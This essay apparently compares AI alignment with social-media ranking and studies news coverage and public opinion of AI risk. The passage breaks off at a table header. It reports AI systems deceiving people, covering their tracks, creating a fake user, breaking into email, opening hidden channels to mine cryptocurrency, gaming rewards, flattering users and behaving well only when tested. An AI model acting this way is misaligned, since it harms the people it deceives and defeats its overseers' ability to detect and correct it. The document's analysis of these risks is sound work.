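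Christiano does not think better scoring will be enough. According to Patel's summary of his view, fixing the ways models cheat and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single present approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. A grader must be able to recognise good work. Facebook's staff could read a post and see that it was a quarrel, but people may be unable to judge the work of a far more intelligent system. Hinton compares people supervising such a system to a five-year-old in charge of a very tough adult.

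The similarity in training therefore only partly supports Christiano's conclusion, which also depends on what agents can do. The comparison with feeds fails on this point, because a feed only ranks posts. It does not plan, and even if Russell is right that a feed could learn to change its users, it could do so only by choosing what they see next. An agent can write and run software, send messages and try another approach when the first one fails.

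Christiano gave his Toronto audience an example from earlier in 2026, when the British government's AI Security Institute was evaluating an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. In Field's account, the agent published malicious code to complete its task, and the software's maintainer stood in its way. The agent covered its tracks, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

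On Masters of Scale, Raskin gives an example from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its security team thought it had found a hacker, but the activity came from an AI that colleagues were still training. The system had opened a hidden channel to the outside world and begun to mine cryptocurrency. Raskin says it did this to buy itself more computing power, though the behaviour alone does not reveal a motive.

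Christiano and Raskin chose these cases because they are alarming, and two cases can't show how often agents behave this way. The Claude agent was trying to finish a task that people had set, not pursuing some grand purpose of its own. But the same is true of the AI in Yudkowsky's example, which destroys humanity while trying to solve a mathematical problem. Facebook's feed, however, could not invent a person to deceive someone who was in its way, whatever ranking weights it was given.

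Agents are also harder to study. Researchers could measure what X's ranking does because it treats people in an experiment like anyone else, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Developers cannot yet solve this by inspecting the model directly. Facebook's staff set the ranking weights by hand and could look them up, whereas developers train a model's goals into it and, as the Center for Humane Technology points out, cannot examine its structure to guarantee how it will behave.

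Few people see any of this. Harris told The Great Simplification that most people know AI as a blinking cursor that explains why their washing machine is broken, and that they can't imagine how a cursor could "go rogue". Someone who judges AI by their experience of chatbots may therefore accept that it flatters people and sells their attention, as Facebook does, but still find Christiano's warning absurd.

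### Whether people will notice faults in time

Facebook learned that reshares were spreading harmful posts and gave them less weight in its feed. Some AI safety researchers find such corrections reassuring. They expect AI to improve gradually, with weaker systems showing milder versions of the dangerous faults for years. They think users will notice these faults, as they noticed that Facebook's feed favored posts that drew clicks, and that companies will assign far more people to fix them than the small field of AI safety could. A few minor disasters would make the danger even more obvious. If very powerful AI instead arrives suddenly, the risk may not become much more obvious before it does, and only people who were already worried will have prepared.

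Critics reply that companies repair the faults their customers can see. Users dislike a feed full of clickbait, so the company changes it. But people like a feed that shows them only opinions they share, and they notice this fault mainly in other people's feeds. Other faults may go unnoticed or not be blamed on the feed. If a company keeps fixing whatever draws complaints, the product will look better every year while the hidden faults remain. Training on human ratings makes this worse because it rewards a system for whatever looks good to the rater.

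The booking assistant in the experiments by Williams and colleagues is a small, concrete case of what the critics fear. Users would have discovered its lies when they had no ticket. After filtering removed the lies, the assistant began steering users in a way they might never recognise. The GPT-4o episode offers some support to both sides. OpenAI noticed the problem and withdrew the faulty product within days. But even crude flattery had passed the company's tests and pleased the users who tried it first, so a subtler version might have stayed in use.

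A fault may go uncorrected even when everyone can see it. In "The AI Dilemma", Harris says that nobody has fixed the misalignment of social media, because journalism, elections and teenagers' social lives have become entangled with it. Raskin is now a little more hopeful. He told Masters of Scale that a quarter of the world's people live in countries that have banned social media for children or say they will, which had seemed very unlikely two years earlier. He also says that he and Harris began predicting the harms in 2013. A correction that takes more than ten years can still do some good against a social media feed, but it would come too late to stop an AI takeover within three years.

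Experience with weak systems may not transfer to more capable ones. Engineers might make a self-driving car behave well with many separate patches, such as one for street signs, and learn nothing about how to control a system that can make its own plans. Facebook's record may also make the problem look harder than it is. People disagree about what healthy public debate looks like, so nobody can say exactly what a feed should aim for. An AI agent could be given a much clearer goal, to do nothing that almost everyone would hate, and that might be enough to rule out a takeover.

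The critics have the stronger argument about hidden faults. Facebook's history shows that a company can find and partly repair faults in software that does not conceal them, but it includes no case of software that does.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, who pieced together Facebook's ranking formula, accepts much of the likeness between AI and earlier technologies but rejects predictions of catastrophe. In the essay "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), he and Sayash Kapoor, his colleague at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet. Although they call AI "normal", they expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes can kill people. The harms they take most seriously include inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and a decline in the quality of information. Critics of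 social media have complained about most of these for years.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a misaligned AI would ever get enough power to cause a catastrophe. They argue that an AI will have to prove reliable at less important decisions before a company trusts it with important ones, and that one that takes instructions far too literally will fail early. They consider deception by AI a serious engineering problem but not a fatal one, because developers can inspect their own systems and use other AI to catch it. They also favor precautions that do not depend on an AI having good goals, such as limiting its access to other systems and monitoring what it does.

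The Alibaba case fits this view quite well, since an ordinary security team caught the system while watching for ordinary hackers. Raskin, though, says the team found it only by accident.

"AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology", a response to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that people do not wait for institutions to approve AI. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 500 million in April 2025 to 1.2 billion in October 2026. But most of them are asking questions rather than handing over important decisions, so this growth is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's case than it seems.

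AI companies' own use of AI is a harder problem. Raskin says people he knows inside the laboratories now write little code themselves and only direct the AI that writes it. If an AI can become dangerous while it is helping to build its successor, caution by hospitals and banks will not prevent it. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that people would have little chance of controlling it.

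Anyone who tests an AI on less important work before trusting it with more also assumes that it will behave the same way later. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained gave good advice to 98 percent of its users. It would have passed a trial with only those users, even though it did not give good advice to the other 2 percent.

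## How the news media frame dangerous AI

Few people will ever see an AI agent deceive someone or break into an email account, so the public depends on news reports. A research finding usually goes through several steps before it reaches the public. Researchers write a paper and their employer publicises it. A reporter looks for people to quote, an editor adds a headline and a picture, and other websites and readers share the result. In 2017, this process turned a minor problem with Facebook's experimental chatbots into a worldwide story about machines escaping human control. Fact-checkers later traced most of the steps.

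### Facebook's bargaining chatbots

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats et al., 2017) describes chatbots that Facebook's AI laboratory trained to negotiate. Two bots had to split a set of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and could not see the other's. If they failed to agree, both scored zero.

The researchers first trained a program to imitate people, using 5,808 negotiations between paid volunteers. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then had it practise against a copy of itself, rewarding it for the points it won. They also added a planning step, in which the bot drafted ten messages, simulated how the conversation might go after each, and sent the one with the best expected score. With both improvements, the bot averaged 8.3 points against the imitator's 4.2. Against people it won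 by only 4.6 to 4.2, and it bargained so hard that just 57 percent of those negotiations ended in a deal. The researchers had told these people they were negotiating with other humans, and few seem to have realised they were not.

The finding that made the news takes up one sentence of the paper. When both bots kept learning, they drifted away from human language, so the researchers let only one learn and kept the other fixed. Dhruv Batra, a member of the team, told the business magazine Fast Co. Design that this happened because the bots got no reward for sticking to English. A bot might, for example, say a word five times to ask for five copies of an item.

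The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people but rewarded them only for points, a very small-scale example of a proxy that didn't match its purpose. The paper also contains a finding much closer to what safety researchers worry about. Some bots pretended to want a worthless item so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up. Nobody had programmed this trick, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the bots had "learnt to deceive".

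### From one sentence to "Frankenstein"

The exaggeration began with Facebook. The company announced the research in a blog post on 14 June, which added to the paper's plain sentence the claim that the bots had "developed their own language for negotiating". Facebook also boasted that they could "think intelligently about what to say". TheWrap's *Facebook Project's Artificial Intelligence Rivals Human Dealmakers* quoted the line about language and reported that the researchers "had to pause the experiment", which makes a routine adjustment sound like an emergency.

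On 14 July Fast Co. Design published an article by Mark Wilson, who had interviewed the researchers. It included an excerpt from the bots' conversation, in which one of them wrote "Balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating the last two words. Wilson explained the missing reward, and the fact-checking site Snopes later found almost no fear-mongering in his article. But the headline was a question about whether "we" should stop AI from inventing languages. The researchers had already stopped it, because they wanted bots that could talk to people. The next morning a reader shared the article on the discussion site MetaFilter, in a thread titled *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?* (2017). Five minutes later, someone in the thread imagined an AI that creates a computer virus.

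The coverage became more alarming two weeks later. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017), a timeline by the Indian fact-checkers BOOM, traces how outlets copied the story from one another. On 29 July the website Inquisitr took the strange conversation from Wilson's article and compared the bots to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian news outlets that ran the story took it from IANS. Their readers learned that Facebook had shut down an AI system, but not that the bots were part of a research project or that other laboratories had seen the same effect.

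McKay (2017), in *Negotiating chatbots fool users, invent language, raise fears of AI*, collected wilder headlines from elsewhere, including "Did we humans just create Frankenstein?" and one in which Facebook's engineers "panic, pull plug on AI". On 1 August the story reached the British newspapers. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) lists the Mirror, the Sun, the Independent and the Telegraph, and attributes all their stories to a single Facebook blog post from June. The Mirror quoted an expert, and its headline, preserved in Citi 97.3 FM's *The ‘creepy Facebook AI’ story that captivated the media* (2017), began "Robot intelligence is dangerous". The BBC noted that the Sun had added pictures of frightening androids; the actual bots were text programs that shared out imaginary hats.

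Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. His team had stopped some experiments and changed the reward. In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a Facebook spokesperson said that the bots' language "wasn't what they set out to investigate". Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible".

The claim that the bots were "shut down" had some basis, however. Wilson told BOOM that the researchers had probably switched the bots off briefly to reprogram them. The worst headlines added that they did so out of fear. The Independent put the shutdown in its headline but explained in the article that the researchers had not been afraid. Anyone who saw only the headline in a social media feed would have missed that explanation.

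The coverage also emphasized the wrong finding. A private code for dividing hats is harmless, and the researchers easily prevented it. The more serious finding was that a program can learn to deceive because deception works, but the Independent mentioned this lower down, as an example of how human the bots seemed. The debunking didn't help much either. When Snopes asked whether it was dangerous to let AI systems develop their own languages, Lewis said no, because such systems are "always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them". But the machine in Yudkowsky's example destroys humanity while trying to achieve the goal it was given. Neither the scare nor the correction gave readers the argument for worrying about unfriendly AI.

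Stories of this kind are much older than Facebook. *If software is narrative*, a study of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, opens with the July 2017 coverage and then shows how competing stories about ELIZA went far beyond what the program could do.

### Musk against Zuckerberg

On 15 July 2017, the day after Wilson's chatbot article appeared, Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before it did harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* (2017), he complained that people would not know how to react "until people see robots going down the street killing people". Asked about such warnings in a live Facebook video on 23 July, Mark Zuckerberg called them "pretty irresponsible" and said that anyone who argued against AI was arguing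 against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

Samuelson (2017), in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, began her report for *Fortune* with "Popcorn, please" and called Musk's tweet the latest punch in a fight. The *Los Angeles Times* gave both men's arguments but also discussed their "differing public personas", describing Zuckerberg as measured and Musk as fond of outlandish remarks. A reader could easily pick a side based on which billionaire seemed more likeable. The two men hardly addressed each other's arguments, since AI could prevent car accidents now and still become dangerous later. In these reports, neither man discussed whether engineers can make a very capable system pursue the right goal.

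The quarrel probably helped the chatbot story spread. Snopes thinks it no coincidence that Musk's warning and Facebook's bots were both among the most popular stories of that July. IANS reported that the experiment had taken place days after the quarrel, but Facebook had published the research more than a month before. It did not come up in the quarrel that Musk had helped found OpenAI, where a researcher had worked on bots designed to invent languages. That work, published in March, does not seem to have frightened anyone.

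Metz (2018) did better in a longer article for *The New York Times*, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, which revisited the quarrel a year later. He described a dinner in November 2014 at which Zuckerberg and his researchers tried and failed to talk Musk out of his fears. He also described a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. OpenAI rewarded it for points, and it collected them by spinning in circles and ramming other boats. Metz thus explained the problem with proxies in two sentences, although the headline still referred to killer robots.

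By then the Cambridge Analytica scandal had broken and Zuckerberg had testified to Congress. Metz wrote that the "public roasting of Facebook" had drawn attention to the unintended consequences of technology in general, and he presented Facebook's troubles as a warning to prepare for more powerful AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, told him that both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were extreme. In 2017 the press had compared Facebook's AI to Skynet, but a year later this article used the company itself as the example, which was a better guide to how technology goes wrong.

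### Which dangers get covered

Memorable stories like the one about the chatbots make up a small part of what the press publishes about harm from AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected English-language online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used a language model to find the 12,385 articles that described at least one harm, and to sort the harms into the seven categories of a risk list compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The figures below show the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each of four categories. An article could count in several.

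| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Misuse | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| Britain | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

Unfriendly AI belongs to another category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The category's share was highest in Israel, at 21.4 percent, and the United States, at 20.0 percent, but even in those countries it came well behind misuse. The category also covers much more than unfriendly AI, including systems that simply work badly, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break.

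A companion study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), counts existential risks separately from more ordinary ones. It covers 16,312 articles about AI harms published in 27 countries over the same period, and uses a different list of risks. About half of the articles (50.6 percent) mentioned risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third (32.9 percent) mentioned legal matters, such as privacy and bias. Existential risks, including loss of control and misalignment, appeared in 7.2 percent, or about 1,180 articles. That is less than 3 percent of the 42,853 AI-related articles in the study's initial collection.

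These figures are rough, because the software that sorted the articles in the 27-country study often disagreed with human readers about the category, and both studies left out most articles behind paywalls. But the gap between 50 percent and 7 percent is too wide for such errors to explain. The gap doesn't show that editors were hiding anything, since news is mostly about things that have happened. By 2024, people had lost money to cloned voices and police had arrested people because of faulty face recognition, but nobody had yet lost control of a powerful AI.

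Political leaning affected coverage. Among the American outlets in the six-country study, those on the right mentioned misuse in 43.1 percent of their articles and discrimination in 36.1 percent, the highest shares of any group. They often meant that the government or technology companies were using AI to suppress conservative opinions. Outlets on the left worried about AI that spreads far-right conspiracy theories or refuses mortgages to black applicants. These complaints are all about who controls the technology, and Americans had been making similar ones about social media for years.

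When writing about system safety, left-wing outlets tended to describe AI that was not good enough, while right-wing outlets tended to describe AI that might end civilisation. Across the 27 countries, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles and left-wing outlets in 6.8 percent. These results do not support the assumption that fear of rogue AI is a left-wing cause, although the right-wing American sample is small, at roughly 460 articles.

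### More warnings after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 changed the amount and tone of coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares articles from the six months before the release with articles from the six months after. The 5,846 articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. Software labelled each sentence about AI with the kinds of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk.

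The share of articles that mentioned some kind of danger rose modestly, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, but the sites also went from 132 articles about AI a month to 842. The number of articles that mentioned danger therefore rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380. Readers would have come across danger far more often, even if they did not think the average article had become much darker. If McCombs and Shaw are right about agenda-setting, that volume matters in itself.

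Vague warnings about AI also became more common. Two annotators read 400 sentences about danger, half from before the release and half from after. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from specific problems such as fraud and cheating in exams. But the share of sentences that mentioned only a broad or unspecified threat from AI also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent according to one annotator and from 16 to 30.5 percent according to the other.

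Sentences like these present AI as frightening without specifying the danger. Someone who reads about "the dangers of AI" has to guess which dangers are meant, and may think of *The Terminator*, a lost job or Facebook. In Entman's terms, such a sentence is barely a frame, because it names a problem but gives no cause or remedy.

Ryazanov and colleagues see a shift towards caution and perhaps alarmism. "Warn" and related words became three times as common, relative to other language about AI. However, people really were issuing more warnings, and accurately reporting that scientists have warned about AI is not alarmist. In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

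Articles also relied more on statements by experts, executives and politicians. The range of experts had long been narrow. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research in which the ten most quoted AI scholars received 70 percent of the space that American and British media gave to such experts over 30 years. Sentences that described AI as thinking, knowing or speaking like a person fell from 3.2 to 2.3 percent of the total, even though reporters were now writing about AI that could hold a conversation.

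### AI on TikTok and YouTube

Many people get their idea of AI from short videos rather than articles. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* describes about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026, with more than two billion views in total. Language models transcribed and sorted the videos, and researchers checked samples by hand and watched many themselves. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that opposed it by about three to one.

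Weighted by views, 43 percent of the enthusiasts' videos were jokes and visual effects made with AI, such as dancing animals, and 25 percent were advice on work, money or finding a job. The enthusiasts rarely talked about curing diseases or transforming civilisation, and only 1 percent of their videos were about scientific breakthroughs. Among the videos against AI, 22 percent were accusations that it steals from artists, 19 percent were about fake videos and misinformation, and 13 percent were about lost jobs. Some people who made videos about jobs blamed a particular person, such as Mark Zuckerberg.

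Existential risk accounted for 8 percent of the views of videos against AI. Many of the most popular were clips of Geoffrey Hinton and other well-known figures, so they repeated the debate among experts rather than starting a new one. Others were stranger, such as a warning that AI could be "very demonic".

Free Systems rightly concludes that popular talk about AI is more everyday than the debate among companies, politicians and safety researchers. But the contrast with the news is smaller than this suggests. If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, existential risk accounted for about 2 percent of views in this sample, compared with just under 3 percent of the news articles from 27 countries. The two studies cover different years and sort their material differently, so the match may be a coincidence. Even so, the figures suggest that newspapers and TikTok both mostly cover other topics.

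The three-to-one ratio deserves less weight. One reader of the study objected that it measures what creators post, not what viewers think, and that people may watch a video because they hate it. Another doubted that a joke made with AI expresses any opinion about AI. Free Systems partly anticipated this by calling the two groups "adopters" and "resisters" rather than positive and negative.

### The rogue agents of autumn 2026

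By autumn 2026 journalists could report on dangerous AI without having to exaggerate the behavior of a program that repeated itself. Field's article on the Hinton Lectures described a real case in which a Claude agent deceived a software maintainer, and included Christiano's warning of a takeover. On 24 November Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, which reported that many people at both companies doubted whether anyone could safely release their strongest internal models.

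These reports frame the danger differently from the headlines of 2017, which presented the problem as machines talking in secret, the cause as a mysterious intelligence of their own, and the remedy as pulling the plug. Facebook had supposedly done that already, so readers had little reason to worry. In Field's article, the problem is an agent that deceives people to complete its task, and the cause is training that rewards a high score. The remedy is unsettled, as Axios found some insiders who thought the problem could be fixed and others who thought training should stop.

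The people who raise the alarm have changed even more. In 2017 the alarm came from headline writers and outside experts, while the people who built the bots said there was no danger. In 2026 the warnings come from people who build AI, including Christiano. An article that quotes them accurately will be frightening even if no editor sensationalizes it.

These articles share some habits with the coverage of 2024. Field's headline features the "sock puppets", the internet's name for fake users, because they are easy to picture, and a lecture series named after Hinton attracts attention partly because he is famous. Christiano attached a condition to his "coin flip" estimate, which people can easily leave out when they repeat the number. "Many employees" could mean dozens or thousands. These are also only a few prominent articles, and the average report on AI that autumn may have looked more like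 the 2024 coverage.

### Panic or caricature

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the coverage. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, author of a book on how the press turned against technology companies, says journalists spread panic. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she recalls a June 2023 *TIME* cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY". She also cites a study of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13 percent were about helpful uses of AI. Fear also attracts readers. A *Guardian* journalist said that his article on the worst AI could do had five times as many readers as its companion piece on the best.

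She mainly criticises reporters for not saying who is behind the warnings. She traces the warnings to two overlapping movements. Rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's writings, try to improve human reasoning, and effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers. She writes that three very rich men paid for hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, who pays for that person's work and what ideas shaped the warning.

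Those are good questions, and journalists should also put them to AI companies, which have far more money. But the answers do not settle whether a warning is true. Weiss-Blatt calls the scenarios "riddled with holes" without identifying any. The content analyses also count against her picture of a press obsessed with doom, since most articles about harm covered other kinds of harm. She could fairly reply that the analyses counted articles, not readers, and that a few terrifying stories may reach more people than hundreds of sober ones.

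The journalists she interviewed defended the coverage, and several compared AI with social media. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said people sense that AI could do far more than Facebook. Matthew Hutson of *The New Yorker* called social media "scary, but still just people being people", whereas AI might act on its own. On this view, coverage of AI is more extreme because the technology is more extreme. Heath also argued that reporters hold companies to account by looking for faults rather than congratulating them.

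Safety researchers and their allies have made nearly the opposite complaint, that journalists caricature the argument until nobody could take it seriously. A 2014 Slate Star Codex parody puts a sensible article about climate change under a disaster-film picture of the Statue of Liberty buried in ice. In another of its mock reports, experts show that one battalion cannot make parachute drops at night and conclude that Russia will not invade Ukraine. The joke is about critics who find a flaw in one story of how AI might cause a disaster and think they have disproved the danger.

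*When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (Conn, 2016), written for the Future of Life Institute, criticizes two articles in the online magazine *Slate*. In one, Michael Chorost argued that an AI without feelings could not want anything and so could not act against humanity. Conn replied that a spell-checker marks mistakes without wanting anyone to spell well, and that a robot told to reach a place will go around an obstacle without caring about getting there. In the other, Adam Elkus accused Stuart Russell of ignoring the question of whose values machines should follow. Russell regularly raises that question in his talks, and Conn says Elkus relied on parts of a single interview.

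She is right on both points, though two opinion pieces are weak evidence about journalism as a whole. *Slate* also published an interview with Russell two days after Elkus's article, and Conn thought it reasonable. In 2014 a Slate Star Codex reader defended the press, writing that most computer scientists at the time talked about AI's dangers as they would about any technology's, so journalists who consulted them reported that. As late as 2018 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni said in Metz's article that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" in his field. The reader's defence is much weaker now that Hinton and Christiano are giving the warnings.

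Sometimes the press reports an alarming argument accurately. The headline on that popular *Guardian* article, "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second", quoted Yudkowsky.

Weiss-Blatt and Conn do agree that writers should not give machines human feelings and motives. Weiss-Blatt argues that doing so misleads people about the risks, and Conn that it makes a machine without feelings seem harmless. This advice would have improved most coverage of Facebook's chatbots. It is harder to follow with the agents of 2026, because a reporter describing a program that creates a false witness and breaks into someone's email will struggle to avoid words that suggest scheming.

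## What news framing does to readers' views: the experiments

People who follow the news closely think about AI differently from people who don't, but that is weak evidence that the news changed their minds. In a March 2020 survey, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults what first came to mind about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Nearly half made a general remark about technology, such as "robots". Thirteen percent gave what the researchers call a "Pandora's box" answer, in which AI takes jobs, spies on people or brings disaster, and 9 percent gave a "social progress" answer, in which it improves life. Only 56 people, about 3 percent, mentioned AI taking over or ending the world.

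People who followed technology news more often were more likely to give either answer. Each step up a four-point scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, was associated with 34 percent higher odds of a Pandora's box answer and 27 percent higher odds of a social progress answer. People who gave a Pandora's box answer also supported AI less than similar people who did not. Perhaps they got the idea from the news and it shaped their opinion. But people who already disliked AI may have thought of a disaster to explain why, and people who care about technology may read more about it and have more to say. Brewer and colleagues concede that the answers could be "reasons or rationalizations".

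The researchers got somewhat better evidence by questioning 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. People who followed technology news nearly every day had become more favourable to AI than people who rarely did, by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4. That fits the news of the time, since 55 percent of the 114 stories the researchers checked presented AI as progress and 33 percent as a danger. Watching science fiction made no clear difference by itself. But science fiction fans who often talked about technology became more negative about AI, perhaps because threatening machines are more interesting to talk about than helpful ones.

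In this follow-up, people did read the news before their opinions changed, but a taste for new gadgets could have led to both. Ruling out every such explanation requires an experiment rather than a survey, because in an experiment the researchers decide at random who reads what.

### Short messages and frightening pictures

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in the March 2020 survey. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some people then read one more sentence, which said either that AI could solve many of the world's problems or that it "could spell the end of humanity". Others read both sentences or neither. The researchers also randomly assigned people to see pictures of Amazon's and Apple's virtual assistants, friendly robots, or villains from *The Terminator* and an *Avengers* film, or to see no picture.

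Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. From these answers the researchers calculated a score from 0 to 4, where 4 is the strongest support:

| Extra text | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Progress | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| Neither sentence | 2.50 |
| Disaster | 2.41 |

Only the difference between the progress and disaster groups was statistically significant, and it was small. Neither group differed reliably from people who read neither sentence. The pictures of film villains had no clear effect by themselves, but pictures mattered in combination with text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the villains beside the disaster sentence and highest (2.70) among those who saw the virtual assistants beside the progress sentence.

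Those two figures are the highest and lowest among sixteen groups of about 120 people each, so the gap between them probably exaggerates the true effect. Still, the result suggests that the frightening androids the *Sun* added to its 2017 story about Facebook's chatbots mattered mainly because the story was frightening too.

Longer texts can also shift opinion. In the study that related Americans' concerns about AI to their use of chatbots, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen gave people articles about either AI's benefits or its risks. The articles affected people's beliefs about AI's impact on society and their support for developing it.

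For *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle showed 1,150 people in Germany an invented newspaper article about robots that work beside people in factories. The article was either positive or negative, and dealt with safety, jobs or workers' autonomy. Which article people saw changed how much risk and benefit they saw in such robots. Among those shown a negative article, people who saw more risk also gave the benefits less weight in their overall judgement, a pattern the researchers did not find among those shown a positive one. Negative news may therefore change how people weigh the benefits as well as how much risk they see, but the researchers analysed the two groups separately, so the evidence is weaker than a direct comparison would give.

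Who delivers a message about AI may matter less than its content. In an online experiment on AI and energy use, Brodeur and his co-authors found that negative messages increased support for regulation, and that whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them made little difference. The experiment does not test Nirit Weiss-Blatt's advice to report who is behind warnings about AI, because scientists and journalists are both fairly ordinary messengers.

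None of these experiments measured fear of losing control of AI. Someone can oppose public funding for AI because of job losses, or support that funding while worrying about an AI takeover.

### Warnings and human-like language

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, did measure that fear, and gave people much more to read. Between January and May 2026, they used Prolific to recruit Americans with no background in computing. Each participant read seven or eight pages taken from three published articles, then answered nine questions about them. The researchers kept the 815 of 900 participants who got at least seven right.

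Two groups read neutral articles about language models, and two read neutral articles about recommender systems. For each technology, one group's article described the software in human-like terms and the other's did not. The human-like article on language models said that nobody fully understands how they "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version used the phrase "the mechanisms behind them".

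A fifth group, which the researchers call "Doomsday", read warnings from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

The warnings clearly changed some opinions. On a five-point scale, this group's rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points, and its confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. In the other four groups, both scores rose slightly. The warnings did not noticeably change how far people expected AI to replace human workers, or how much responsibility they assigned to users and developers when an AI system caused harm.

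The results on losing control are harder to interpret. Participants rated three statements before reading and three different ones afterwards. The earlier statements were fairly easy to accept, for example that people may rely too much on AI for important decisions. The later ones went further, for example that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. These are the average scores, where a higher number means more concern:

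| What people read | Number of people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Recommender systems, human-like wording | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Recommender systems, plain wording | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 |
| Warnings | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 |

Scores fell in every group, even among people who had just read that AI might destroy humanity, most likely because the later statements were more extreme, not because the reading reassured everyone. Hou and colleagues classify the warning group's fall of 0.14 as inconclusive. Comparing the groups with one another is more informative, because they all answered the same questions and started from almost the same score. The people who read warnings ended the most concerned, but only about 0.2 points above those who had read ordinary articles about language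 models.

Human-like wording made almost no difference to readers' views. The researchers used Bayes factors, which express how much better the results fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the Bayes factors favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. On losing control, the results fitted "no effect" about seven times better than an effect.

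Following Weiss-Blatt's and Conn's advice on human-like language may make reports more accurate, but this experiment suggests it would not quickly change what readers believe. The human-like texts said that models "think", as many newspapers do every day, and were much milder than the Facebook headlines about Frankenstein. Hou and colleagues add that small effects could build up over years of reading.

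### An evening at Harvard

A live argument might persuade people more than a few pages of text do. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, before questions from the audience. One of Kestin's objections was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better able than other AI to understand human values.

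In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies continue largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two sets of answers the researchers could match, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

That jump looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, and the researchers took the midpoint of each. The median answer rose by one range, which counts as 20 points. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

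People who knew little about the subject moved the most:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
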